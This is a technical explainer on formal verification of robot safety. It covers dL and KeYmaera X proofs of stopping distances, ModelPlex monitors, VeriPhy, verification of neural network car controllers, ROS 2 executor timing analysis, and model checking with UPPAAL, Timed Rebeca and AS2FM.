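In a RoboChart model, a move takes no time, so a proof about the model cannot show that a rover stops before it hits a wall. That requires a model in which the rover's position changes continuously while its software makes decisions. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is for reasoning about such hybrid systems, and the KeYmaera X prover implements it. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X among its applications.

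### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives in a straight line towards a wall. Its position is x, its speed is v, and the wall is at m. It can accelerate at up to A and brake at b, and its software makes a decision at least once every e seconds. On a ROS robot, e is the reaction time of the whole chain of nodes from sensor to wheels, which depends on how the computer schedules them.

In dL, an engineer describes the robot as a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations:

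ctrl: a := −b ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?m − x > D; a := A)

plant: t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ e}

Here ∪ means a choice between alternatives. The software may always brake, and it may leave a stationary robot where it is. The question mark introduces a test, and dL discards any run that fails it, so the robot may accelerate only if the wall is farther away than a safe distance D. In the second line, x′ = v means the position changes at rate v, and t is a clock. The conditions after & prevent braking from making the robot roll backwards and ensure that the software must run again by the time t reaches e.

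The safety claim is

b > 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ e > 0 ∧ v = 0 ∧ x < m → [(ctrl; plant)*] x < m

The star means zero or more repetitions. [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. The motion can end at any moment up to e, so the claim covers every moment of a drive of any length.

The program specifies when the robot is allowed to accelerate but leaves open when it actually does. This kind of description is called a control envelope, and a proof about it covers every controller that takes only the actions it permits.

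### Deriving the safe distance

A robot that brakes at b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop and covers v²/(2b). In the worst case, it has just decided to accelerate and can't change its mind for e seconds. In that time it covers ev + Ae²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Ae, and then it needs (v + Ae)²/(2b) to stop. The safe distance is the sum:

D = ev + Ae²/2 + (v + Ae)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev)

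For v = 1 m/s and A = b = 1 m/s², braking alone takes 0.5 m. With e = 0.1 s, the distance is 0.5 + 2 × (0.005 + 0.1) = 0.71 m. With e = 0.3 s, it is 0.5 + 2 × (0.045 + 0.3) = 1.19 m, so more than half of it is due to the delay.

If an engineer underestimates e, the robot can have a serious collision even though the proof is correct. Suppose the software uses 0.71 m but the robot actually takes 0.3 s to react. At 0.72 m from the wall, it decides to accelerate. By its next decision, it has covered 0.345 m and is moving at 1.3 m/s. It now needs 0.845 m to stop but has only 0.375 m left, so it hits the wall at about 0.97 m/s, almost its speed when it decided to accelerate.

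### How the proof works

The loop can run any number of times, so the proof uses an invariant:

m − x > v²/(2b)

The invariant means that the robot can always stop before the wall. It is true at the start, because v = 0 and x < m, and it implies x < m, because v²/(2b) is never negative. Each pass through the loop must also preserve it. While the robot brakes, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. If it accelerates, the test with D ensures that it can still stop before the wall after e seconds.

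KeYmaera X breaks the program into parts by rules such as

[α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P

which means that P holds after a choice exactly if it holds after both alternatives. Eventually, only inequalities between real numbers remain, and an algorithm can decide these. The result holds for all permitted values of A, b and e, so an engineer who fits better brakes changes a number and keeps the proof.

### Stationary and moving obstacles

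In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove this condition for a robot that drives along arcs on a flat surface. They modelled its controller on the dynamic window algorithm, which considers only speeds and turns from which the robot can still stop.

To simplify the arithmetic, they measured the distance to an obstacle along the x and y axes and took the larger value. This is safe but cautious, because an obstacle 1 m away on the diagonal counts as about 0.71 m away, so the robot in the example above would not accelerate towards it.

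Moving obstacles make it harder to define safety, since no robot can prevent a person from walking into it. Mitsch and colleagues proved several versions of safety, with different assumptions about the obstacles. The distances below are for the same robot with e = 0.1 s and obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s, brake at 1 m/s² or more and react within 0.5 s.

| Version | What the robot ensures | What it assumes about obstacles | Distance needed to accelerate |
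|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits an obstacle | They don't move | 0.71 m |
| Passive safety | It never hits an obstacle while it is moving | They have a known top speed | 1.91 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves them room to stop | Their braking and reaction time are also known | 2.91 m |

For passive safety, the extra distance is how far the obstacle can travel before the robot has stopped. The robot needs up to 0.1 s to react and 1.1 s to brake, so an obstacle at 1 m/s adds 1.2 m. Passive friendly safety adds the obstacle's reaction and braking distances, 0.5 m each.

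One of the article's tables lists much shorter distances for passive safety than the proved formula gives. For the same robot with e = 0.05 s, the table lists 0.61 m and the formula gives 1.70 m. The table's passive-safety column is identical to its column for stationary obstacles, so this is probably a copying mistake, and robot designers should use the formula.

These margins limit a robot's speed. With e = 0.05 s, the robot can pass an obstacle 0.25 m away, such as a door frame, at up to 0.61 m/s if obstacles are stationary. If obstacles can move at 1 m/s, the limit falls to 0.12 m/s.

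Mitsch and colleagues give two formulas for passive friendly safety, and neither quite matches their description of it. The formula in their overview requires the obstacle to be able to stop if the robot has stopped and left it enough room, so a robot that stopped too close would also satisfy it. The detailed version requires that room to remain at all times, which is impossible because a person can walk up to a parked robot. A better formula would require enough room at the moment the robot stops. The formula in their proof files may differ from both.

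They also proved a version for robots that cannot see all around them. Such a robot is responsible only for obstacles in its field of vision, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path.

A robot that never moves satisfies all of these properties, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a safe robot can reach a waypoint. It needs a low enough approach speed V, with

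Ve + V²/(2b) < 2Δ

where Δ is how far from the waypoint it may stop. For the 25 cm tolerance of the nuclear rover's Navigation node, with b = 1 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, V must be below about 0.9 m/s. The theorem shows that no run overshoots the goal region and that at least one run reaches it. The model also lets the robot stay where it is, so other runs may never get there. For a stricter controller, Mitsch and colleagues proved that every run stops in the goal region by a deadline, provided that the deadline is long enough.

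KeYmaera did 85% of the proof steps automatically. People supplied the invariants, which were crucial, and most of the other manual steps simplified arithmetic. For motion along arcs, the proofs also needed invariants for the differential equations, for example that the robot stays within a square around its starting point whose size depends on how far it has driven.

### Errors in sensors and brakes

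Mitsch and colleagues extended the model to robots that don't know exactly where they are or how fast they are going, or whose brakes are weaker than expected. Each error makes D larger. For the robot at 1 m/s with e = 0.1 s and a stationary wall:

- If the position estimate can be wrong by 0.18 m, the robot adds 0.18 m, which makes 0.89 m.
- If the measured speed can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the robot assumes that it is moving at 1.1 m/s, which makes 0.84 m.
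- If the brakes may deliver only half their power, b falls to 0.5, which makes 1.32 m.

A position error of 0.18 m was one possible explanation for the nuclear rover's worst stop in simulation. The proof requires an upper limit on position error that always holds, and nobody has established one for that rover.

Engineers can choose the error limit from a statistical distribution, such as two standard deviations, and Mitsch and colleagues note that the guarantee then becomes a probability. If the errors are normally distributed, about one measurement in 22 lies outside two standard deviations, so a robot that takes ten independent measurements per second would exceed the limit about every two seconds.

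### ModelPlex: from a proved model to a monitor

The proofs concern a model, and the software on a robot may behave differently. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses the proved model to generate runtime monitors, which check whether the real robot still matches the model. Monitors generated from node contracts check messages but are not backed by any proof about motion.

The method has four steps:

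1. An engineer proves the safety claim for the whole loop, as above.
2. ModelPlex takes a single pass through the loop and gives each variable an old value, such as x, and a new value, such as x⁺. It then asks whether some run of the program could lead from the old values to the new ones. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives this question as ⟨α⟩(x⁺ = x), for all variables that the program α can change.
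3. The prover transforms the question, by proved steps, into a formula that contains only arithmetic.
4. The robot evaluates this formula with its measured values while it runs.

For the controller in the wall example, the result is

a⁺ = −b ∨ (v = 0 ∧ a⁺ = 0) ∨ (m − x > D ∧ a⁺ = A)

along with the condition that the software has reset the clock and left the other variables alone. Each choice in the program has become an "or", and each test has become a condition. The formula contains no differential equations or loops, so a robot can evaluate it quickly. It also doesn't matter how the software arrived at a⁺, so the controller can be a black box.

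This formula is a controller monitor, which checks a command before it reaches the motors. A model monitor also checks the motion. After braking for t⁺ seconds, for example, the robot's speed should be v − bt⁺, and t⁺ should be at most e. A prediction monitor checks whether the chosen command would keep the robot safe until the next decision even if the robot's motion deviated from the model by a limited amount.

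When a monitor detects a violation, the robot switches to a fallback, usually braking. How well the fallback works depends on the violation. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s, 0.65 m from the wall, and the planner commands it to accelerate. The controller monitor rejects the command because the distance is below the 0.71 m required to accelerate. The robot brakes instead and stops 0.15 m from the wall.

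Now suppose that the brakes are worn and deliver only 0.5 m/s². After 0.1 s of braking, the speed is 0.95 m/s instead of 0.9 m/s, and the model monitor reports a violation. But the fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing. It needs 1 m to stop and hits the wall at about 0.59 m/s. Detecting that the model is wrong doesn't make the robot safe, so the model has to allow for weak brakes from the start.

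A safety theorem for the monitored robot therefore assumes that the robot starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, that the monitor runs at least every e seconds on measurements that are correct or within the error the model allows, and that the fallback works as modelled. Because of sensor noise, measured speeds never match v − bt⁺ exactly, so a monitor derived from a model without measurement error would report violations constantly.

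### VeriPhy: from a formula to machine code

The monitor formula uses exact real numbers, but computers round them. The programmer or the compiler could also introduce a mistake into the monitor. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that carries the proof through to the program that the processor executes.

The chain uses three provers: KeYmaera X for the safety of the model, Isabelle/HOL for the arithmetic, and HOL4 for CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its machine code behaves like the source program. To rely less on KeYmaera X itself, the team also built a verified checker for proofs exported from it, according to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page by Rose Bohrer.

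VeriPhy handles rounding with interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for each number. If the distance to the wall lies between 0.70 and 0.72 m and the threshold is 0.71 m, the test is inconclusive. A safe monitor treats this as a failure and brakes. The Dafny proof about the debris-grasping arm had no such protection against rounding.

The remaining requirement, which Bohrer and colleagues describe as the faithfulness of the physical environment, is that the world behaves as the model assumes. The monitors check this while the robot runs. The team also tried the controller and monitors on commodity robotics hardware. Such trials can show whether the model's assumptions are realistic for a cheap robot with imperfect wheels and sensors, and how often the fallback takes over, though they can't strengthen the proof. A 2019 follow-up covered ground robots that follow waypoints,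 and the team later changed the underlying theory to make verified execution more robust and support more kinds of models.

### Contracts between moving parts

In dL, parts of a program run one after another or as alternatives, but a robot's nodes run at the same time. Mitsch and colleagues placed the obstacle's controller before the robot's, and observed that they could have swapped the two because neither controller reads a variable that the other writes, and only the equations of motion use both results. When this condition holds, an engineer can analyse parallel controllers in any order.

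Many components do exchange data, however, and Müller, Mitsch and colleagues developed contracts for them in a series of papers from 2016 to 2018, ending with *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*. Unlike the ROS contracts, these contracts also cover continuous motion, and KeYmaera X can combine the component proofs into a proof for the whole system.

Motion also makes the timing of messages part of the contract. Suppose a perception component measures the distance to an approaching person and sends it to the controller. The robot and the person each move at up to 1 m/s, so the distance can shrink at 2 m/s. If the message is 0.2 s old, the true distance may be 0.4 m less than the value the controller receives. The contract therefore needs limits on how fast the distance can change and how old the message can be. The controller then subtracts 0.4 m before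 it compares the distance with D. If ROS drops a message, the next one arrives later than the contract allows, and the guarantee no longer applies. RCL cannot express such a contract because its "eventually" has no deadline.

*Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems* (2019) also addresses components that run in parallel in dL. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) covers, outside dL, components connected in chains and in feedback loops, which were also the hard case for the ROS rules.

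The 2024 paper distinguishes between weak and strong satisfaction of a contract. In the usual definitions, a component weakly satisfies a contract if its guarantee holds for as long as its assumption has held, and strongly satisfies it if the guarantee also holds for a short time afterwards. When components depend on each other in a loop, this extra time lets each component's guarantee outlast the assumption it relies on, which keeps the next component's assumption true. Invariants like the one in the wall example lead only to weak satisfaction, so they are not enough on their own to close a loop. The paper leaves tools for checking these contracts to future work.

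### Proofs around learned controllers

A neural network has no readable rules that an engineer could write into ctrl. But an engineer can still prove that a control envelope is safe and then make sure that the network stays inside it. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, compare three ways to do this, all based on the ModelPlex formula:

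- Monitoring: the network drives, and a fallback controller overrides any unsafe action.
- Shielding: if the network's preferred action is unsafe, the car takes the safe action that the network rates highest.
- Verification: before the network ever drives, a tool searches for states in which it would choose an unsafe action.

For the robot and the wall, verification means checking that

m − x > v²/(2b) → the network's choice satisfies the controller monitor

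for every position and speed. If it holds, the network needs no monitor, and the proof for the loop covers drives of any length. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced this method under the name VerSAILLE. They applied it to networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft and proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time. In other scenarios, the networks were unsafe, and the tool listed all the regions where they failed.

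*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) addresses the same division of labour without depending on KeYmaera X. A prover can reason symbolically about the physical world and the conventional software, but the network needs a different kind of analysis, and the difficulty is combining the two results. In the paper's example, a car's software calls the network at fixed intervals. The dL models are more flexible because they only require a decision at least every e seconds.

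Prebet and colleagues worked on a public case study in which a network drives a car along one lane of a simulated highway. The car ahead may brake as hard as it can at any time, while the network's car can rely only on a weaker minimum braking power. Suppose both cars are 5 m long and drive at 20 m/s, the car ahead can brake at 5 m/s², and the network's car can rely on 4 m/s² and reacts within 1 s. To hold its speed safely, the network's car must be at least 35 m behind the car ahead, measured from the same point on each car. This is the 20 m it travels while reacting, plus the 50 m it needs to brake, minus the 40 m the car ahead travels before stopping, plus one car length.

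KeYmaera X checked the eight published proofs in about three minutes total. A verification tool took 3.6 hours to analyse a neural network that the researchers had trained in the simulator highway-env, and found nearly 15,000 regions in which the network could choose an unsafe action. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead braked hard, there were 3,593 crashes.

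The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations from starting points at which the car could still avoid a crash. The car ahead braked hard, and the network's car had only its minimum braking power. The network crashed in 996 runs without protection and in none with either a monitor or a shield. The network's average reward, the simulator's score for good driving, rose from 5.44 to 16.47. The monitor was a Python version of VeriPhy, without the original's guarantees about compiled code.

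They traced the failures partly to training in a simulator where cars rarely brake hard, which gave the network little opportunity to learn how to respond. To train a second network, they gave cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision and began most runs from states where a crash was avoidable. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead, yet the tool still found 11,059 regions with unsafe choices. Simulations started from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking car ahead. Having no crashes in 1,000 random runs is compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.3%, whereas the tool searches for unsafe choices directly.

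In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking car ahead, the network's car crashed even when it performed an emergency stop, although the dL proof rules this out. The simulator moves the cars in short time steps instead of continuously, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. In almost all cases, the crash that the network itself had caused still happened with the finer steps.

The simulator also differed from the written specification in more basic ways. Its default "brake" action lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The proof did not apply to such a car, so the researchers switched the simulator to direct control of acceleration before they trained their own networks. The shield normally acts only when the surroundings match the model, but in this simulator they rarely did, so the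 shield would have been off most of the time. The researchers therefore relaxed the check to test only whether the car could still avoid a crash. They also widened the check's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified range.

Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct and the simulator as faulty because the model followed the written specification. They acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong, and that there may be no written specification to settle the question.

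## Message timing and scheduling

The proofs of safe motion need an upper limit on how long a robot takes to react, but the contracts between ROS nodes only require that it react "eventually". On the nuclear rover, an hour's delay between a red reading and the order to drive to the door would not violate them. Anyone who relies on these contracts is therefore assuming an unwritten deadline. Whether the rover meets it depends on parts of ROS that the contracts leave out, mainly the message queues and the scheduler that decides when each node can handle its messages.

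### From publisher to callback

A ROS 2 node runs its code in callbacks, functions that run in response to events. A timer callback runs at regular intervals, and a subscription callback runs after a message arrives. When a laser scanner's callback publishes a scan, ROS 2 passes the message to a lower layer of middleware, usually an implementation of the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry standard for exchanging data.

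*A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of sending a message. In synchronous mode, the publishing callback sends the message itself and can't do anything else until the send is complete. In asynchronous mode, the callback leaves the message to a separate thread, so the callback finishes sooner but the message may arrive later.

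On the subscriber's side, the message joins a fixed-size queue and waits until the executor, the part of ROS 2 that chooses which callback runs next, picks the subscriber's callback. The executor runs in an ordinary thread, so the operating system can also delay it.

Queues commonly keep the latest ten messages, so a new message replaces the oldest one when the queue is full. The callback always takes the oldest message left. Suppose a scanner publishes every 50 ms, but the subscriber's callback can run only every 250 ms. The queue loses four out of five scans, and the callback takes one that is 450 to 500 ms old, by which time a rover moving at 1 m/s has travelled about half a metre. A queue with room for only one message would lose just as many scans, but the callback would get one at most 50 ms old. Neither queue ensures that outputs stay available, which the join rule for contracts assumes.

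Engineers control this behaviour through quality-of-service settings, which each publisher and subscription has:

- History sets how many messages to keep.
- Reliability is either "reliable", which resends messages lost on the network, or "best effort", which doesn't. Reliable delivery does not protect a message from being overwritten in a full queue.
- Deadline sets the longest acceptable gap between messages on a topic, and ROS 2 can notify the node when a gap is longer.

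The publisher's and subscription's settings have to be compatible. If a subscription requires reliable delivery and the publisher offers only best effort, ROS 2 does not connect them. The subscriber then receives nothing, even though both nodes are running and the message types match.

The deadline setting limits only the gaps between messages, so it does not supply the limit missing from the contracts. A planner that published a new plan every 100 ms would always meet its deadline, even if each plan used a scan that was a second old.

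### How the executor delays and starves callbacks

The default executor has a single thread and works in rounds. At the start of a round, called a polling point, it collects the callbacks that are ready, at most one instance of each. It then runs them one at a time without interrupting any. Timers go first, followed by subscriptions, service requests and service replies. Callbacks of the same type run in the order in which the program registered them. The executor doesn't collect more callbacks until it has finished the round.

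A callback that becomes ready just after a polling point waits for the rest of the round, even if it has a higher priority than the callbacks left in it. If the round includes a path planner that takes 200 ms, a message about an obstacle can wait that long before the executor detects it. A backlog takes even longer to clear, because each round handles only one message per subscription.

Casini, Blaß and colleagues (2019) gave the first full description of this scheduler in *Response-Time Analysis of ROS 2 Processing Chains under Reservation-Based Scheduling*, working from its source code. They tested it with callbacks that each ran for half a second. A service request that arrived in the middle of a round had to wait for the next round, while timers that expired after the request arrived still ran in the current one.

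The 2018 release of ROS 2 exempted timers from polling. In later releases timers also have to wait for a polling point, and a timer that runs too late skips an activation. The events executor, added in 2023, replaces the polling rounds with a queue of events. According to *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024), standard scheduling theory for periodic tasks applies to this executor under certain conditions. The 2026 survey also reports that the Jazzy release moved towards running callbacks in order of arrival. A timing result for one release may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the robot's own code has not changed.

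The single-threaded executor can't postpone a callback forever, because it runs every callback collected in a round before starting the next round. The multi-threaded executor can do so when engineers put callbacks in a group whose members must not run at the same time. While one member runs, the others must wait, and an idle thread may refresh the list of ready callbacks. A high-priority member can then rejoin the list and run again before a low-priority member that was already waiting. If this keeps happening, the low-priority callback never runs.

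Teper and colleagues found configurations that cause this starvation. According to the survey, two earlier analyses of the multi-threaded executor had missed them. Teper and colleagues also proposed a change to the executor and proved that it prevents the problem. Without such a change, a node with correct code can violate even a contract that only requires something to happen eventually.

### The worst reaction time of a chain

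In a simplified example, a robot has a sensor node, a planner and a controller, each with its own processor core. Each node runs on a timer, reads the latest available data when it starts and publishes its result when it finishes. Messages take no time to arrive, and the nodes' execution times add up to 40 ms.

| Node | Runs every | Execution time | Longest delay it adds | Total since the event |
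|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 50 ms | 5 ms | 55 ms | 55 ms |
| Planner | 100 ms | 30 ms | 130 ms | 185 ms |
| Controller | 50 ms | 5 ms | 55 ms | 240 ms |

In the worst case, an obstacle appears just after the sensor has taken a reading. The next reading starts 50 ms later and is ready after another 5 ms. The planner has just started with older data, so it takes 100 ms to start again and 30 ms to finish. The controller has also just started, which adds 50 ms and 5 ms. In general, the limit is

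reaction time ≤ Σ (Tᵢ + Rᵢ)

where Tᵢ is the period of node i and Rᵢ is its response time, from when its timer expires to when it finishes. Message delays come on top.

In the wall example from the proofs of safe motion, using 40 ms as the reaction time would let the robot accelerate when it is only 0.58 m from the wall, but it needs 1.04 m.

The same three callbacks can have very different limits depending on how the engineer sets them up. If they share one executor, each may have to wait for the other two, so every response time rises to 40 ms. The delays don't build up further, because all the work that can arrive at once takes 40 ms and the next timer expires only after 50 ms. The formula then gives 90 + 140 + 90 = 320 ms. This limit is safe but probably pessimistic, since callbacks that run one after another can't all just miss each other's output.

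If the timers are instead aligned so that each node starts as the previous one finishes, the worst case falls to about 140 ms. If the sensor's message triggers the planner and the planner's message triggers the controller, the worst case is 90 ms, but the planner must run twice as often.

Researchers distinguish the reaction time from the data age, which is measured back from an action to the reading that caused it. According to the survey, Günzel and colleagues proved that their maximum values are equal once the system has warmed up. Teper and colleagues automated the choice of timer periods, priorities and the assignment of nodes to executors for an autonomous racing car's software. This lowered the calculated limit by up to 50.2% and the longest measured delay by 19.8%. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) fixes the order of callbacks in advance. On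 a reference system based on the driving software Autoware, this made delays vary less than in standard ROS 2.

### Response-time analysis

The 2019 analysis by Casini and colleagues calculates such limits without running the robot. It needs the worst-case execution time of every callback, the highest rate at which outside events can arrive, and the least processor time that the operating system gives each executor. For a subscription callback i on its own processor core, the central idea is

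Rᵢ = eᵢ + Σⱼ nⱼ eⱼ

where e is an execution time and nⱼ is the largest number of times that callback j can arrive before callback i starts. (The full version also counts earlier instances of i.) Since nⱼ depends on Rᵢ, the analysis searches for a value that satisfies both sides.

The sum includes every other callback on the executor, whatever its priority. Because of the polling points, priorities lower the limit only for timers, so registering the obstacle callback first does not improve its calculated worst case.

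Casini and colleagues applied the method to move_base, the package at the core of the nuclear rover's Navigation node. The model had seven callbacks on two executors, one for local and one for global planning. The execution times used in the model were the longest observed in a case study at Bosch. Global planning took up to 200 ms, more than ten times as long as local planning, so they gave it a separate share of the processor.

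One study compared two designs for the path from odometry to wheel commands, one in which timers trigger the callbacks and one in which messages do. The worst delay was 80 ms longer with timers. This difference is one sensor period, the longest that a new reading can wait for the next timer. However, the timer design handled irregular sensor messages better, and its upper limit on delay was lower once the irregularity exceeded about 150 ms.

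These calculations are for a robot that didn't exist, because move_base had not yet been ported to ROS 2. They also use an observed maximum rather than a proven worst case, so the limit would no longer hold if a crowded map made local planning take longer than it ever had at Bosch.

*Response Time Analysis and Priority Assignment of Processing Chains on ROS2 Executors* (2020) showed that the existing analysis was "both optimistic and pessimistic". An optimistic limit is dangerous because the real delay can exceed it. Casini and colleagues later published a revised version of the analysis with a corrected lemma about chains on a single executor.

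### Timed automata for queues and executors

A timed automaton can model a queue with little more than a counter that goes up when a message arrives and down when a callback takes one. If a message arrives while the counter is at its maximum, the automaton enters an overflow state. UPPAAL checks whether any permitted combination of delays leads to that state.

Suppose a sensor publishes every 50 ms, give or take 5 ms, and a controller empties its queue every 100 ms. Two messages arrive per cycle on average, but a queue that holds only two can overflow, because messages at 55, 100 and 145 ms can all arrive between two consecutive reads by the controller. Testing might never reveal this, whereas UPPAAL would report it.

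*Formal Verification of ROS-based Robotic Applications using Timed-Automata* (Halder, Proença and colleagues, 2017) applies timed automata to the first generation of ROS. It models the safety controller of the Kobuki, a small wheeled robot, with separate queues for messages from the wheel, bumper and cliff sensors, and another queue for callbacks. The paper checks the model for queue overflow and for interruptions by higher-priority publishers. The model covers communication within one controller but not the robot's movement. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2* (2024) uses similar automata for ROS 2, including a topic with three publishers and two subscribers.

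Dust and colleagues also modelled the executor. They built reusable UPPAAL templates for callbacks, communication channels and two versions of the single-threaded executor, with and without polling for timers, according to the survey by Casini and colleagues. An engineer can check a whole chain, or one node at a time to keep the model smaller. The checks cover callback delay and buffer overflow, and UPPAAL returns an example run when one fails. Separate templates cover the multi-threaded executor, with its locks and callback groups, and the operating system's scheduling.

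In experiments, Dust and colleagues also found that timers could run much later in newer releases than in Dashing, the last release that exempted them from polling. The survey classifies these studies by executor and timing assumptions but not by the size of system they can handle, which is usually the main limit on exhaustive search. In *Verifying ROS-based Applications Using Timed and Stochastic Timed Automata*, Backeman and Seceleanu directly address the maximum reaction time of designs that mix timers and message-triggered callbacks.

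All of these models need someone to describe the system a second time for the model checker. Foughali and others avoided this for robots built with GenoM3, a language for specifying robot components. A template turns a GenoM3 specification into working code, and other templates turn the same specification into formal models. *GenoM3 Templates* (2018) describes two templates for formal models. One produces a Fiacre model for model checking, and the other produces an RT-BIP model, whose tools look for invariants and use them to prove properties.

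The RT-BIP model can also run on the robot in place of the ordinary component, linked to the same user-written algorithms, and enforce timing properties as it runs. At the time, the engine could not run all the components of a robot's functional layer (the software that handles sensing and movement) this way. The method also requires components written in GenoM3, so it doesn't help with existing ROS nodes.

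### Timed Rebeca: five robots on one map

Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, modelled a whole system of moving robots. In Timed Rebeca, actors exchange messages, and each actor has its own queue. A message can have a delay and an expiry time, so a scanner can be written as an actor that sends itself a new message every 100 ms.

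The system has five square robots, 0.4 m on each side, and a server that plans paths and tracks positions. The robots cross a map of 50 × 50 cells on intersecting routes. In the model, they jump from cell to cell in one of eight directions, and each jump takes as long as the real movement would. The cells are 0.255 m wide, which is small enough that two robots can't pass through each other between jumps.

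Trinh and colleagues also require each jump to take more than two scan periods, so that a robot doesn't outrun its sensor. This limits the speed to 0.255/0.2 = 1.275 m/s with a scan every 100 ms, and to 0.91 m/s with a scan every 140 ms.

They wrote matching ROS 2 code by hand and ran it five times for each of six configurations.

| Scan every | Robot speeds | States explored | Result of model checking | Failed simulations |
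|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.3 to 0.8 m/s | 19,264 | No violation | 0 of 5 |
| 100 ms | 0.3 to 0.7 m/s | 20,554 | No violation | 0 of 5 |
| 100 ms | 0.4 to 0.9 m/s | 15,747 | No violation | 0 of 5 |
| 140 ms | all 0.9 m/s | 3,074 | Collision | 3 of 5 |
| 100 ms | all 0.5 m/s | 6,816 | Collision | 2 of 5 |
| 140 ms | 0.6 to 1.0 m/s | 1,740 | Collision | 5 of 5 |

The first check took 496 ms. The collisions show the value of exploring every order of events. If each run fails with probability 0.4, there is about an 8% chance that five simulations of the fifth configuration would all pass.

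Two of the three colliding configurations kept within the speed limit, although the paper attributes the collisions to violated safety constraints. In the fifth configuration, the robots drove at less than half the limit but collided because they all had the same speed and waiting time and reached the crossings together. Keeping within the speed limit is therefore not enough to prevent collisions, and each configuration needs its own check.

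This sensitivity to speed also makes the positive results fragile. In the model, a robot set to 0.5 m/s takes exactly 0.51 s to cross a cell. A physical robot's wheels might run 3% slow on one floor and not on another, and nobody would have checked that configuration.

The check for reaching the goals is also weak. The requirement is that all robots eventually arrive, but the formula is satisfied if they do so in at least one run. Trinh and colleagues explain that the model checker stops when it finds such a run. The published property file lists this check alongside the collision check. If both ran in the same search, the search would end before covering every run, although the paper describes it as exhaustive.

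The study compared the model with a simulation, not a physical robot. The ROS 2 code generated its own laser scans and moved the robots in small steps. Fifteen successful simulations in the three safe configurations are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18%. Both versions use a 0.3 m stopping zone regardless of speed. A robot moving at 0.9 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 0.4 m to stop, so the third configuration could be unsafe on a physical robot.

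The model also omits the delays described earlier in this section. The paper's rules for translating ROS 2 into Rebeca don't mention the executor, and in the published code, scans and new paths reach the robots without transmission delay.

To test how far the method scales, Trinh and colleagues put ten robots on a 100 × 100 grid and kept their paths within a 50 × 50 area. The model checker generated 434,615 states and 2,151,259 transitions on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. It ran out of memory with longer paths or more robots, which they attribute mainly to storing each robot's full path in every state.

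### AS2FM: sampling runs instead of searching all of them

Statistical model checking avoids the memory problem by simulating enough random runs of a model to estimate a probability. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia et al., 2025) applies it to ROS 2 systems controlled by a behaviour tree, a tree-shaped program that repeatedly decides which of the robot's skills to run.

Engineers describe the ROS nodes and the surroundings as state machines in an extended form of SCXML, a standard format. AS2FM reads the behaviour tree from the file the robot uses, but engineers still have to model how its individual actions and conditions behave. AS2FM then translates everything into a network of Markov decision processes (state machines whose transitions can be random) for the tool SMC Storm.

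The case study is an assembly robot that may drop the block it is carrying. The model has 14 state machines. The requirement is that the robot either finishes the move or, if the move is aborted, starts its recovery routine within a set time. The ROS contracts have no such explicit deadline.

SMC Storm estimated the probability of meeting the requirement at 0.499. The block fell in half of the runs, so the robot must have failed to recover almost every time it fell. The tree checked for a fallen block only before the move began. Henkel and colleagues replaced one node in the tree with one that keeps checking during the move, and the estimate rose to 1. Verification took less than a second on a laptop processor.

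They had asked for a maximum error of 0.01 with 95% confidence. A standard formula for the number of runs this requires is

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 18,400 runs. This number doesn't depend on the model's size, though a larger model makes each run longer. In a test with a robot on a grid, the running time grew linearly with the grid's size, while that of BehaVerify, an exhaustive tool for behaviour trees, grew exponentially. BehaVerify was faster on grids up to size 110.

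Sampling is faster but gives less certain results. With an error margin of 0.01, an estimated success probability of 1 still allows up to one run in a hundred to fail, and Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can miss rare cases. The paper reports no measurements from a physical robot. The 50% chance of dropping the block is an assumption, though the missing check would be a fault at any drop rate.

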